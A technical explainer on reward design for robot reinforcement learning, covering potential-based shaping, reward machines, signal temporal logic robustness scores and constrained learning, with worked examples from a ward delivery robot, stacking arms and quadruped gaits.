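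### Bonuses and loops

Replay cannot help if no stage ever earns a reward, so an engineer may want to reward progress directly. Doing this carelessly can change what the robot learns to do. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to keep its balance and ride to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, because it earned the reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

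In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the cyclist's problem to a row of states with no discounting. Every step gives a reward of −1, except the last one, which reaches the goal and gives 100. If each step forward also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. The cyclist then gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and with enough repetitions it can collect more than any goal reward.

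Subtracting 3 from the reward for each step back fixes this. A round trip then gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the bonus was added. In effect, each state now has a score (0, 3, 6, 9), and the bonus for a step is the change in score.

The ward machine already prevents this kind of loop because it has no transition from Delivering back to Fetching. The robot receives the bonus for entering Delivering only once per run, even if it puts the medicine back and picks it up again. The stages are therefore what Zhai and colleagues call "one-way" subgoals, and their Pacman player learned faster when it was rewarded for reaching such subgoals.

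A bonus given only once can still distort the route, though. Suppose one cupboard is two moves from the start and twelve from the bed, and another is six moves from the start and four from the bed. With γ = 0.9 and a reward only for delivery, the route through the far cupboard is worth 0.9^9 = 0.39 and the route through the near one 0.9^13 = 0.25, so the robot should use the far cupboard. Adding a bonus of 1 for the pick-up changes the values to 0.59 + 0.39 = 0.98 for the far cupboard and 0.90 + 0.25 = 1.15 for the near one. The robot now takes the longer route because it reaches its first reward sooner.

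### Why potential-based shaping is safe

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid both problems. They attach a score Φ(s), called a *potential*, to every state, and pay for each move from s to s′ the bonus

B(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is the difference in scores from the bicycle example, with the new score discounted. Adding B to the reward does not change the best policy, whatever values Φ takes.

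The proof takes a few lines. The optimal Q-values of the original task satisfy the Bellman equation, which says that the value of an action is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here E is the average over possible next states, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

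Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

The term Φ(s′) can move inside the maximum because it is the same for every a′. Now write Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). The equation becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[ r + B(s, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation of the task with the bonus. With γ below 1 it has only one solution, so Q̂ gives the optimal Q-values of the new task. They differ from the old ones by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in state s, so the best action in each state stays the same.

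As Klassen notes, the same subtraction works for the value of any policy. A policy that falls 0.01 short of the best in the new task also falls 0.01 short in the original. This matters because training normally stops at a policy that is only nearly optimal.

Conversely, Ng and colleagues showed that any other kind of added reward may produce a suboptimal policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. An engineer who knows that the ward has only one cupboard can safely give a plain bonus for the pick-up, as long as the robot still gains by going on to the bed. Without knowing the layout, the engineer needs to base the bonus on the potential.

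The theorem doesn't guarantee fast learning. A badly chosen potential can make the robot explore in the wrong direction for a long time. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, which would reduce learning to looking one move ahead, but if those values were known, training would be unnecessary. Ng and colleagues approximated them on a grid where the robot had to collect four numbered flags in order before reaching the goal. Their potential was an estimate of the remaining steps, based on the number of flags already collected. A reward machine provides this kind of count for any rule.

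### Scoring the stages

Camacho, Varley and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*, score each stage as γ^d, where d is the smallest number of transitions from that stage to the goal. With γ = 0.9, the goal has a potential of 1, the stage before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. A robot two stages from the goal can advance, stay or fall back:

| Move | Calculation | Reward |
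|---|---|---|
| Advance to one stage away | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 | 0 |
| Stay two stages away | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 | −0.081 |
| Retreat to three stages away | 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 | −0.154 |

No move earns a positive reward, and Camacho and colleagues pay no separate reward at the goal. It may seem odd that the robot has any reason to finish. The reason is in the potential of the goal. Over a run of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the discounted rewards add up to

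γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the robot reaches the goal after T steps, the total is 0.9^T − Φ(first state). If it never does, the first term shrinks to 0 and the total is −Φ(first state). Finishing is therefore worth 0.9^T more than not finishing, and more the sooner it happens. If the goal had a potential of 0, runs that reach it would also total −Φ(first state), and the robot would have no reason to prefer one run to another. Textbook shaping sets the potential to 0 in all final states and adds the goal reward separately. Giving the goal a potential of 1 has the same effect as a separate reward of 0.9 on arrival.

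Under this scheme, breaking the rule is exactly as bad as never delivering. If Violated has a potential of 0, a robot that drives into the closed bay while fetching immediately receives 0 − 0.81 = −0.81, and the run ends. A robot that stays in the Fetching stage forever receives −0.081 per step, which with discounting also adds up to −0.81. The original reward gave 0 for both outcomes, and shaping preserves the preferences that the engineer wrote into it. If a violation is supposed to be worse than a failed delivery, the engineer has to add a penalty or a limit.

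Toro Icarte and colleagues also compute potentials from the machine, but with the opposite sign. In their coffee task, the robot earns 0.09 for each step it spends without coffee, nothing for picking the coffee up, and 0.9 for stepping on a decoration, which ends the run. The best policy stays the same, as the theorem requires, but the immediate rewards favor going without coffee or stepping on a decoration over picking the coffee up. This shaping sped up Q-learning on the grids but lowered the performance of every method in a continuous world of bouncing balls. The sign may be part of the reason, though their experiments used only this one.

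Potentials attached to stages, whatever their sign, also give the robot no guidance until it completes a stage. When the ward robot is five moves from a cupboard, it gets −0.081 for each of the first four moves, and it would get the same for driving the other way. Only the fifth move, which reaches the cupboard, earns a different reward. This matters less when the stages are shorter.

### Stacking blocks

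In Camacho and colleagues' experiments, every stage is one action long. They simulated a robot arm that uses an overhead camera image of a table to choose a pixel at which to pick up or put down an object. The images are 320 by 160 pixels, and either action is possible at each pixel, so there are 102,400 possible actions. A neural network estimates the Q-value of each. The basic task was to stack one red block on another, which takes one pick and one place.

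They compared four versions of the learner, with a reward only at the goal, with shaped rewards, with the stage as an extra input, and with both shaped rewards and the stage input. Shaped rewards alone did not produce a good policy, even for this task. Early in training, the network learns from demonstrations that red pixels are good places both to pick up a block and to put one down. Once the arm holds one block, the other still looks like something to pick up. The image shows how many blocks are on the table, which would be enough to tell whether to pick or place, but the network did not learn to use this.

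The estimated Q-values show the confusion. Here γ is 0.7, and the first column of numbers follows from the formula for the potentials.

| Situation and action | Correct value | With stage and shaping | With shaping only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks on table: pick | 0 | −0.021 | −0.073 |
| Two blocks on table: place | −0.147 | −0.152 | −0.090 |
| One in hand: pick | −0.21 | −0.355 | −0.150 |
| One in hand: place | 0 | −0.061 | −0.112 |

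Both networks rank the right action first, but with shaping alone the margins are 0.017 and 0.038, so a small error is enough to reverse the ranking. With the stage as an input, the margins are 0.131 and 0.294.

In two variants of the task, the learner with shaping alone did not need the stage information. It succeeded when the arm had to put a small block on a big one, presumably because the size of the remaining block showed what to do next. It also did as well as the full method when the simulator changed the blocks' colour whenever the gripper held one. It still struggled to put a green block on a red one, where the visual difference was not distinctive enough. So the stage information helps when the network has trouble reading the stage from the image, even though none of these tasks strictly required memory.

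The largest gain came in a kitting task, in which the arm had to put three coloured blocks into their designated bins. With both the stage and shaping, the learner reached a good policy after about 2,000 training steps. With shaping alone, it took 10,000 to reach an acceptable one, a fivefold difference, although the figure in the paper's abstract is six. With the stage alone, it never found a good policy. Each training step in the stacking experiments involved 40 attempted picks or placements. At that rate, and at ten seconds per attempt, a physical arm would need to work nonstop for about nine days to complete 2,000 steps and 46 days to complete 10,000.

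The learners behind those figures also had a good deal of help. Camacho and colleagues built the machine from demonstrations by recording which combinations of facts followed one another, and demonstrations made up half of the stored experience that all four learners trained on. Hard-coded detectors reported whether each block was in the hand, on the table or in its bin. The comparison shows what the stage adds, in simulation, for a learner that already has this help.

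### Teaching a robot to trot

In *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Policies Using Logical Rules*, DeFazio, Hayamizu and Zhang (2024) applied reward machines to a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. Their rules describe gaits. In a trot, the front-left and back-right feet leave the ground together, then the other two do. The reward machine uses only four facts, which are whether each foot is touching the ground. A trot has two stages, and the most complicated gait has five. The robot repeats the stages indefinitely, so there is no final stage.

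At every step the robot receives a reward for following the commanded speed without wasting energy. When it reaches the next pose of the gait, the program multiplies that reward by 1,000. This is not potential-based shaping, and the robot duly exploits it: the faster it steps, the more often it collects the bonus. Here the loop is the desired behaviour, so DeFazio and colleagues only had to control its speed. They set a minimum number of time steps between transitions, which the operator can change while the robot walks, and added a timer to the robot's state so that the reward remained Markov. (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, likewise add clock readings to the state, to handle rules about real-valued measurements over time.)

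To test what the stage contributes, DeFazio and colleagues trained three other learners without it. One received nothing in its place, another received the current foot contacts, and a third received the foot contacts plus the states of the last twelve time steps. They trained each learner on six gaits, five times per gait, for at least 100 million simulated steps. The learner with the stage collected reward faster on every gait. Its lead was larger on the three more complex gaits, and largest on the half-bound, which they designed.

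All four learners received the same rule-based reward, including the thousandfold bonus. The experiment therefore isolates the benefit of remembering the stage, but doesn't test whether a rule-based reward teaches a gait faster than another reward would. The learner with a history was given only twelve time steps, less than half a cycle of a five-stage gait, which takes at least 25. A network with a longer memory might have done better, though it would have had to learn which parts of the past matter.

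All six gaits transferred to the physical A1 robot without further training. The robot walked along an outdoor concrete path under joystick control, used the intended sequence of foot contacts and changed its stepping frequency on command. DeFazio and colleagues report this as a demonstration and give no count of falls. The faster training took place entirely in a simulator running 4,096 robots at once.

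### Finding the way within a stage

Work from 2025 and 2026 deals largely with long stages, in which the robot needs many moves to complete the next transition. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) gives the policy the location of the next subgoal as an input. This allows hindsight experience replay, which lets the robot learn something about reaching places even from failed attempts. If the robot sets out for the cupboard and ends up at the linen store, the program also stores the run as a successful trip to the linen store.

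Their method also separates what the robot must do from what it must avoid. For each stage, a program finds the transitions from which the automaton can never recover and turns them into a safety condition. In the ward machine, it would mark every transition into Violated. The learner then trains one function to estimate future reward and another to estimate the lowest safety value that will occur from now on, which is negative if the robot will break the rule. The robot takes the action with the highest estimated reward among those with a positive safety estimate.

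The table shows how often a simulated four-legged robot satisfied the whole rule after five million training steps, averaged over five runs. The options method trains a separate policy for each subgoal, and the reward machine uses counterfactual experiences and shaping.

| Task | Constrained Q-learning | Options | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | 98.8% | 91.2% | 1.2% |
| Two goals in any order | 98.8% | 76.2% | 2.5% |
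| One goal, one forbidden region | 85.0% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| Region forbidden until the first goal | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Endless loop, one forbidden region | 77.5% | 0% | 0% |

On a simulated quadcopter and a simple moving point, the reward machine again stayed below 4%, except when the point had to reach two goals in any order, where it reached 61.3%. For both robots, the options method roughly matched or beat constrained Q-learning on tasks without a forbidden region, so constrained Q-learning has its clearest advantage on tasks that combine goals with prohibitions.

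The automaton supplied the subgoals and safety conditions that hindsight replay and the safety estimate used, and the results depended on both techniques. When Manganaris and colleagues removed hindsight replay, average success over all tasks except the loop fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. The reward machine never had hindsight replay, so it is debatable whether it was a fair baseline, though Manganaris and colleagues argue that adding it would require substantial changes. When they replaced the worst future value in the safety estimate with the usual sum of future costs, success on tasks with a forbidden region fell from 75.4% to 4.6%.

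They also trained a policy to guide a robot arm past three points in a storage cabinet without touching the wall or the table. It succeeded in all 16 simulated runs and then worked on a real arm, in a cabinet whose geometry matched the simulation exactly. The value estimate accounts for only the current subgoals, so the robot may approach one in a way that makes the next harder to reach. This is similar to the problem with the hierarchical learner that overshot its turning points.

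Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, keep the potential and extend it into the stages. A language model writes the machine from a description of the task, and a model that can interpret images decides which facts hold in each camera picture. An image model also estimates how close the robot is to the next transition, as a number p between 0 and 1. If the stages have values v(u) and v(u′), and the transition between them pays r, the potential is

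(1 − p) · v(u) + p · (r + γ · v(u′))

If Fetching is worth 0.81, Delivering is worth 0.9, and γ is 0.99, the ward robot's potential halfway to the cupboard is 0.8505. From there, the bonus is about −0.0005 for moving on to p = 0.6, −0.0085 for standing still, and −0.0165 for going back to p = 0.4, so it favors moving toward the cupboard. A wrong estimate of p can slow the robot down, but because the bonus is potential-based, the error does not change which policy is best.

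Parac and Ardon tested this on a gridworld, a robot-arm domain and a three-dimensional world in which the robot collects objects. In all three, their method succeeded more often than earlier methods that derive rewards from image models. The progress estimates sped up learning without changing the final performance. The program allows for labelling errors by tracking a probability for each stage, which requires the image model's error rates. Parac and Ardon estimated these rates from recordings with correct labels, so the method still requires some labelling.

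### Ranking runs instead of pricing stages

All these methods need numbers for the rewards, and the automaton itself does not determine them. Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, use it only to rank runs. Each run receives a score of

w₁ × (subgoals completed in order) − w₂ × (distance to the next subgoal)

with w₁ much larger than w₂. Take w₁ = 100 and w₂ = 1. A run in which the ward robot has picked up the medicine and stopped eight squares from the bed scores 92. One that ended a square short of the cupboard scores −1. The program records only that the 92 beats the −1, and trains a neural network to assign rewards whose totals put pairs of runs in the right order. The robot then learns from the network's rewards. In one version the program trains the network once, on random runs. In another it keeps adding new runs and retraining as the robot improves.

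Alinejad and colleagues report that their approach outperformed reward machines and a method based on temporal logic on six simulated tasks. Four of the tasks used grids no larger than eight by eight, and the other two involved a car in hilly terrain and a warehouse robot. However, their reward-machine baseline gave a reward of 1 for each correct transition and subtracted 0.1 per step, without including the distance to the next subgoal as the ranking score does. Some of the advantage may come from this distance information rather than from ranking.

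They also prove that the learned policy is nearly optimal, assuming the network's total for most runs is close to the true value. Ranking the runs correctly is not enough to guarantee this. Suppose three runs are worth 1, 2 and 10, and a robot must choose between the middle run for certain and a coin toss between the other two. It should choose the toss, which is worth 5.5 on average. If the runs were instead worth 1, 9 and 10, their ranking would be the same, but the robot should choose the middle run.

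## Rewarding how closely a movement meets a rule

Suppose the ward robot must stay at least half a metre away from people. A yes-or-no fact records only whether it did, so passing a patient at 0.51 metres counts the same as passing at 2 metres, and passing at 0.49 metres counts the same as hitting her. Formulas in signal temporal logic (STL) describe measured quantities, such as this distance, over windows of time. Each formula has a *robustness score*, a number that measures by how much a movement satisfies or violates it.

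### From distances to a score

The simplest STL formula is an inequality, such as d ≥ 0.5, where d is the distance to the nearest person in metres. The temporal operators are those of LTL with a time window attached, so G[0,10] φ means that φ is true at every moment of the next ten seconds. The score of a long formula follows from the scores of its parts:

| Formula | Score at time t |
|---|---|
| d ≥ c | d(t) − c |
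| d ≤ c | c − d(t) |
| ¬φ | the score of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two scores |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two scores |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest score of φ from t + a to t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest score of φ from t + a to t + b |

A movement satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if its score is negative. For φ U ψ, each moment in the window gets the smaller of ψ's score at that moment and φ's lowest score up to then. The formula's score is the largest of these values.

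Suppose the robot must always stay at least 0.5 metres from a person and must at some point come within 0.2 metres of a target. It takes three measurements, one per second:

| | Second 0 | Second 1 | Second 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from person | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | |
| Margin (distance − 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | smallest: 0.1 |
| Distance from target | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | |
| Margin (0.2 − distance) | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.1 | largest: −0.1 |

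The robot kept its distance with 10 centimetres to spare, which scores 0.1, but stopped 10 centimetres short of where it had to be, which scores −0.1. Because the rule joins these two requirements with "and", the whole run gets the lower score, −0.1.

Only one of the six measurements determines this result. If the robot had stayed 2 metres from the person throughout, the run would still score −0.1, so improving any term except the worst does not raise the learner's reward. Taking the minimum also means comparing numbers in different units. If a motor exceeds its torque limit by 0.05 newton metres, the margin is −0.05, which counts as a smaller failure than stopping 10 centimetres short. If distance were measured in millimetres, the margin at the target would be −100 instead of −0.1.

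### Smoothing the minimum

A soft minimum lets every term count. One common version is a weighted average of the scores z₁, z₂, …, in which low scores get more weight:

S = π₁z₁ + π₂z₂ + …, where πₖ = e^(−βzₖ) / (e^(−βz₁) + e^(−βz₂) + …)

If β is 0, S is the plain average of the scores, and as β grows, S approaches their minimum. For the scores 0.1 and −0.1 with β = 10, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88, and S is −0.076.

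The sign of a smoothed score can be wrong. Suppose the robot stays farther from the person, so that its scores for distance and for reaching the target are 0.3 and −0.1. With β = 1, S is 0.06, a positive score for a robot that never reached its target. With β = 10 the sign is right, but S falls from the earlier −0.076 to −0.093 even though the robot keeps a larger distance, because the distance score gets much less weight as it rises.

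*Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) calls a smoothed score *sound* if a positive value guarantees that the exact score is positive, and *reverse-sound* if a negative value guarantees that the exact score is negative. One smoothed score it analyses has neither property, except in the limit where the approximation becomes exact. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) achieves soundness by using approximations that never exceed the true minimum or maximum, so a run can satisfy the rule and still get a negative score. For instance, −(1/k) · ln(e^(−kz₁) + e^(−kz₂)) never exceeds the smaller of z₁ and z₂, but with k = 10 and both scores at 0.05 it gives −0.019.

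### Dividing one score among many steps

The robustness score of a run is final only when the run ends. A learner that receives the score at that point gets a measure of the whole run, but no information about which of several hundred steps made it good or bad.

One way to divide the score is to give the robot a reward equal to each change in it. In the example, the score is −0.8 after the first measurement, −0.4 after the second and −0.1 after the third. Without discounting, the rewards of −0.8, +0.4 and +0.3 add up to the final score of −0.1. The robot's state must include its smallest margin from the person so far and its best margin at the target so far, because the next reward depends on them. Those two numbers are enough for this rule, but "whenever a patient calls, reach the bed within 30 seconds" requires a timer for every unanswered call.

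*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) divides the task by choosing a timetable. If the robot must visit A and B within 160 steps, the program might schedule A for step 35 and B for step 120. The robot then has one subgoal at a time. It earns reward for getting closer to each subgoal and for completing it, plus the robustness score at the end. The program tries many timetables and favours those to which the learner assigns a high estimated value. In five simulated environments, the method improved the success rate by an average of 31.6% over the best earlier method. It does not handle rules that contain "or", or rules that repeatedly set new deadlines.

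Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, fix the route as well as the times. They first compute a tube, a region that moves and changes size over time, and any movement that stays inside it satisfies the rule. In the round version, the reward at each step is the tube's current radius minus the robot's distance from its centre. The robot needs a clock but no record of its past movement. In one test, a cart had to swing up a pole, balance it and visit two places on schedule, and training took about 15 minutes. The learned policy left the tube slightly between seconds 10 and 12, when the cart was due at the first place. Jagabathula and colleagues point out that the cart recovered, where some conventional controllers would have failed completely. But the guarantee covers only runs that stay inside the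 tube, and a policy trained to maximize total reward can leave the tube briefly if that earns more reward elsewhere.

### Two robots and a hot dog

In *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*, an early demonstration on physical robots, Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019) used robustness scores to train two robots to prepare and serve hot dogs. A Jaco arm turned on the grill, cooked the sausage, put it in a bun and applied ketchup. A Baxter robot served the hot dog once it was ready and a customer was there. Li and colleagues rejected STL because its score depends on the whole run, so the reward would come only at the end and would not be Markov.

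The rules are written in a variant of LTL whose facts are inequalities, then translated into automata, with 22 stages for cooking and 8 for serving. The reward at each step is the robustness score of the conditions for leaving the current stage. These conditions concern only the present moment, so the score can be computed at every step. If there are several ways to leave a stage, the robot receives the score of the one closest to being met. If the next transition depends only on something outside the robot's control, such as a customer arriving, the robot loses reward for moving, so it learns to wait.

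The policies trained in simulation for six hours on cooking and three on serving, then ran on the real robots. This transfer was fairly easy because the policies only planned a path for the gripper and a motion capture system tracked most of the objects. Two methods that imitated 200 demonstrations never completed the cooking task in simulation.

The robot learned to reach a place sooner than it learned to flip the grill switch. The reward for reaching rises as the robot gets closer, while the reward for flipping changes only when the switch flips. This suggests that graded rewards help, although the two movements also differ in other ways. Li and colleagues did not train a robot with stage rewards alone, so the size of the benefit is unknown. They also used a safety filter to correct dangerous movements, and this filter noticeably improved the final policies.

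Rewarding the robot with a distance score at every step can also discourage it from finishing its task. Suppose the ward robot stands 0.1 metres short of the cupboard, the bed is eight metres beyond it, and the robot drives one metre per step. With γ = 0.9, waiting there forever brings a penalty of 0.1 per step, for a discounted total of 1. If the robot picks up the medicine, the bed becomes its target, and the penalties during the drive add up to 7 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 5 + …, or about 23. Without a large enough reward for delivery, the robot does better by never picking up the medicine. Potential-based shaping avoids this by rewarding only changes in a score. Li and colleagues suggest switching to it for automata that contain loops.

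### Walking, trotting and bounding

*Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) uses STL to train a single policy for three gaits on a simulated Barkour, a four-legged robot from Google. The robot should walk at up to 0.7 metres per second, trot at up to 1.7, and bound at higher speeds. In bounding, the front legs land together, and then the hind legs do. The formulas limit torque, tilt and body height, require the robot to follow the commanded speed, and describe the foot contacts of each gait. The bounding rule, for example, requires the front pair and the hind pair each to land within the time window. Atasever and colleagues wrote the formulas by hand and took most thresholds from 50 recorded runs per gait by three specialized policies.

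At each step, a program scores the last 30 time steps (0.6 seconds, or roughly one cycle of slow walking). For each of safety, speed and gait, it combines the scores using the soft minimum described above and compresses the result into the range from −1 to 1 so that large margins do not dominate the reward. The reward is a weighted sum of the three results, minus a penalty for effort.

The table shows how often the robot's average speed came within 15% of the commanded speed, in 20 runs at each one. The four learned rewards had the same training budget.

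| Source of the behaviour | 0.3 to 1.6 m/s | 1.9 m/s | 2.0 m/s | 2.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL rules written by hand | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Barkour's standard reward | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| STL rules written by GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward code written by GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Switching between the three specialists | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The specialists are a weak comparison at the highest speeds, because the recorded bounding runs went no faster than 1.8 metres per second. The handwritten rules have a clearer advantage in gait. Judging from videos, Atasever and colleagues found that only the policy trained with these rules consistently used the intended gait across the range of speeds. With the standard reward, the robot reached 1.9 metres per second without bounding. However, at 0.3 metres per second the robot used almost twice as much energy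 per metre with the rules as with the standard reward, while at 1.6 it used less.

Atasever and colleagues compared the policies after 400 million training steps, so the results show what the robot learned but not how quickly. They ran all the tests in simulation, whereas the A1 robot, trained with a reward machine, also walked outdoors.

The robot's performance depended heavily on the length of the scoring window. With a window of one step, the robot matched the commanded speed in every run but did not consistently use the right gait, since one instant does not show the order in which the feet land. Windows of ten steps or more produced the right gaits. Changing gait was harder. The robot switched from trotting to bounding in 50% to 90% of runs with a ten-step window, but in at most 30% with a twenty-step window. It switched from bounding to trotting in at most 10% of runs with a ten-step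 window, but in at least 85% with a twenty-step window. No window length tested worked well for both changes.

In a follow-up, *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) had two language models write formulas without thresholds. A program filled in the thresholds from the recorded runs and discarded any formula whose median score on those runs was negative. With the rules from Qwen 3.6, the robot followed every commanded speed up to 2.1 metres per second but used the wrong gait at 1.3 and below. With those from GPT-5.5, it used the right gaits up to 1.3 but missed the commanded speed at 1.9 and above. The handwritten rules were again the most consistent, this time with 100% success at 2.1.

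Long windows reduced success more here. With Qwen's rules, success fell from 100% with a one-step window to 28% with thirty steps. Atasever and colleagues explain that "always" takes the worst value in the window, so an old mistake keeps lowering the reward after the robot has corrected it. In another test, GPT-5.5's rules didn't prescribe a gait, and the robot bounded at every speed. At 0.3 metres per second, it followed the command perfectly, but its body bobbed up and down.

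### Formulas that move a reward machine

Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, use STL formulas to trigger the transitions of a reward machine. During a run, their program calculates the range in which the final score must lie. After two measurements in the earlier example, the score for reaching the target is at least −0.4, which the robot has already achieved, and at most 0.2, because a distance cannot be negative. The formula is certain to be satisfied once the lower end of the range rises above zero, and certain to be violated once the upper end falls below zero. The machine can move to another stage at either point.

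In the first test, an agent had to pick up a key and open a door in gridworlds of increasing size, with five training runs per method and size. On the 12 by 12 grid, the agent with the machine needed 27 steps on average, against 926 for an ordinary learner. The averages imply that only one of the five ordinary learners solved the task. On the 7 by 7 grid, the two methods did equally well. The formulas in this test only check whether the agent has the key and has opened the door, so the gain comes from the stages, and the test does not show whether graded scores help.

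The second test makes better use of signal temporal logic (STL). A cart balancing a pole had to visit region A on the left, then go to region B on the right and stay there. It earned a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching A, and 10 in B. Some learners stayed on the left and kept collecting 2 per step. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues added a second machine that ends the episode if the cart stays on the left for 300 consecutive steps, beginning anywhere between steps 100 and 200. The cart learned the full task in all ten training runs with this machine. Without it, some training runs produced a policy that usually reached only A.

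One recommendation is to use short time windows for formulas that trigger transitions and long ones for formulas that judge complete runs. In a simulated highway test, being too close to another car for ten steps triggered a transition. After training, a 100-step formula was used to check whether the car eventually kept to the right lane.

### Stages, margins or both

Bozkurt and colleagues translate STL formulas into reward machines with timers. They tested these in five simulated environments where a cart or robot arm had to visit two regions in order without leaving a safe zone. A harder version also required it to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. Learners that received the running robustness score as their reward, along with a record of past measurements or a neural network with memory, did much worse once this deadline applied, but those using the reward machine still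 learned near-perfect policies. Replacing the machine's graded transitions with yes-or-no ones hardly changed how often the learner satisfied the rule, so the stages and timers were enough for that in these tasks. Grading mainly made the policies safer against small disturbances, because it generally increased the margin by which they satisfied the rule.

Grading affects learning speed more when a single stage is long. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata* (Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues, 2023) trained a Q-learner to cross a 6 by 6 grid before a deadline. With shaping based only on the automaton's stages, it learned no faster than with a sparse reward. With a robustness-based reward, learning was faster but unstable. The fastest method combined the two, using the automaton to select the next region and the remaining distance as a potential.

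A graded score needs a measurement that reflects progress. The straight-line distance to a bed behind a wall shrinks even as the robot drives into a dead end. "Medicine in hand" has no natural distance, so a stage reward suits it better. For the ward robot, an engineer could use stages for the order of the delivery, distances along the corridors as a potential within each stage, and a graded margin for keeping away from people. That margin still competes with the other rewards, so the best policy may pass a patient at 0.4 metres if an early delivery earns enough reward.

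## Enforcing rules as limits during training

When engineers enforce a rule as a limit, the robot maximizes its reward only among policies that respect the rule, so the rule doesn't compete with the other rewards. They can use a *constraint*, which limits an average, for example to one entry into a closed bay per ten trips. Or they can use a *shield*, which blocks or replaces every action that would take the robot into the bay.

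A constraint describes the policy that training should produce. During training, the robot may break the rule any number of times, and it learns what to avoid from these violations. The finished policy should meet the limit on average, but it can still break the rule on a particular trip. A shield works from the first training step and can rule out violations altogether, but it needs a model of where each action can lead and is only as reliable as that model. It also stops protecting the robot when someone switches it off.

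### Limits on average cost

A task with average limits is a *constrained Markov decision process*. It has the usual states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor, plus cost functions C₁, …, C_K and a limit d₁, …, d_K for each. The learner looks for the policy π that

maximizes J(π) subject to Jₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for every k

where J(π) is the expected discounted sum of rewards and Jₖ(π) is the expected discounted sum of the k-th cost.

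On the ward, the cost could be 1 for each entry into a closed bay and 0 otherwise, with a limit of 0.1. An automaton can provide this cost by assigning 1 to the transition into Violated. In the examples below, the trip continues after a violation, so a robot that cuts through the bay can still collect its reward.

Discounting loosens such a limit. With γ = 0.9, an entry on the fifth move counts as only 0.9^4 = 0.66 of an entry, so a limit of 0.1 would allow it on 15% of trips. The examples therefore use undiscounted counts.

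### Finding the right penalty

The multiplier method puts a price λ on each unit of cost and adjusts the price during training. With a single cost J_C and limit d, the learner maximizes

J(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of λ per entry. After each batch of trips, the program updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (observed cost − d))

Here η is a step size. Suppose the limit is 0.1 entries per trip, the robot averaged 0.3, λ is 1 and η is 5. The new λ is 1 + 5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 2, so the penalty for each entry doubles. If the next batch averages 0.05 entries, λ falls to 2 + 5 × (0.05 − 0.1) = 1.75. The engineer chooses a limit that has a plain meaning, and the program searches for the penalty that achieves it.

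The search can oscillate. With γ = 0.9, the ten-move route through the bay is worth 0.9^9 = 0.387 and the fourteen-move detour around it is worth 0.9^13 = 0.254. The bay route therefore gains 0.133, and the robot should take the detour whenever λ is above 0.133. Suppose λ starts at 0 and the learner always finds the best route for the current λ. In the first round, every trip goes through the bay, and λ jumps to 5 × 0.9 = 4.5. The robot switches to the detour, and λ falls by 0.5 per round. After nine rounds λ is back at 0, and the robot returns to the bay. Overall, the robot enters the bay on exactly 10% of trips, but only because it does so on every trip in one round out of ten.

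Real policies change gradually, which softens these swings. But *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) notes that multiplier methods are often unstable in training and sensitive to settings such as the starting value of λ. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) adds that these methods cannot guarantee safety at any given time, however well they work in practice.

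Since a shortcut through the bay saves time, the best policy under this average limit enters the bay on one trip in ten, the most the limit allows. An engineer who wants the robot never to enter would have to set the limit to 0, which is hard to meet when the robot's movements are partly random.

### Barriers

A log barrier replaces the adjustable price with one that rises steeply near the limit. The learner maximizes

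J(π) + (1/t) · log(d − J_C(π))

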